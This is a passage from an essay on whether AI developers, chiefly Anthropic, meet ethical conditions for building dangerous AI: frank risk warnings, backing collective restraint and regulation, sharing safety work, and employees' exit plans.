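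A third condition is an open warning about the risk. A company can't get everyone's consent, but it can tell people enough to let them object and demand laws against what it is doing. Even some of the strictest critics would think a little better of a developer that loudly told the public it might be building a doomsday machine and begged them to shut down its whole industry. Anthropic's warnings to investors and its staff's statements are unusually frank, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been less frank on television. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, describes a September 2026 interview with Amodei. Asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to arguing that Coxon hadn't mainly been worried about Anthropic,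 which Coxon denied almost immediately.

Amodei might answer that a single probability would mislead people. In his November essay he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", because the danger depends on how carefully people build it, and he thinks the right choices can make the danger very small. That is a fair reason not to give a fixed number, but he could still say how dangerous AI will be if companies carry on as they are.

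The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it weakens its promises and lobbies for self-serving regulation. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the statement and released it the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public for more than $81 billion, and that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. Not all of them think that building AI is wrong. Soares signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to advance as fast as possible. Amodei's general reply to such criticism is that Anthropic has made many mistakes but has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that people trust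 the company more than its current commitments justify.

A company that blames its rivals for the race must also give real support to collective restraint. Otherwise its excuse is no better than that of Sassan, who could have stopped Baxter. Soares isn't sure whether it can be moral to build such a technology more safely than others would, but he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

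In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI backed the effort as a company, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces its statement that the world may "at some point in the future" need to pace AI. This support is useful, but it is for being able to slow down later, so people can sign such a letter and keep building at full speed now.

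The laws a company asks for are a better test of its support. In October 2026 someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to turn into legal language. Mowshowitz quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and objects that offering a weak draft as a starting point is a bad sign.

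Amodei's November proposals are much stronger. He asks for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Lotz also quotes him saying that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. If Anthropic lobbies for this as hard as it has competed, it will have done much of what the condition requires, though it would still fall short of the restraint that Carlsmith wants. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow down. Karpf's objections are a reason to let governments set the pace, but not to reject a proposal that would give them the power to do so.

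The last condition is that the company share its safety work with rivals. In Case 3, A offsets nothing if it keeps its methods secret or if B ignores them. A should also share them before it releases its own system. Some work should stay private, because methods that make models more capable would help B build something worse. Safety methods and capability methods can be hard to separate, as with RLHF. Anthropic was therefore right to keep discoveries that could speed up other developers out of METR's published assessment, as long as it doesn't also withhold what would make their systems safer.

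There is some evidence that Anthropic's practices spread. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. By November the evaluators had started work, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. But a recommendation doesn't mean that rivals have changed anything, and Amodei's stories about job candidates don't show how much less dangerous other companies' systems have become. Any such reduction in danger has to be larger than the danger Anthropic adds, and nobody can tell from this evidence whether it is.

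Employees can't make a company meet these conditions, but they can decide beforehand what would make them leave. Carlsmith arranged to publish his general views on AI without Anthropic's approval, and says he will treat being unable to write as he wants as a strong reason to leave. He also plans to manage his finances so that he would be comfortable if he quit or if the company's shares lost their value. A safety researcher could also decide to resign if managers keep using her results to justify releases and never to delay one.
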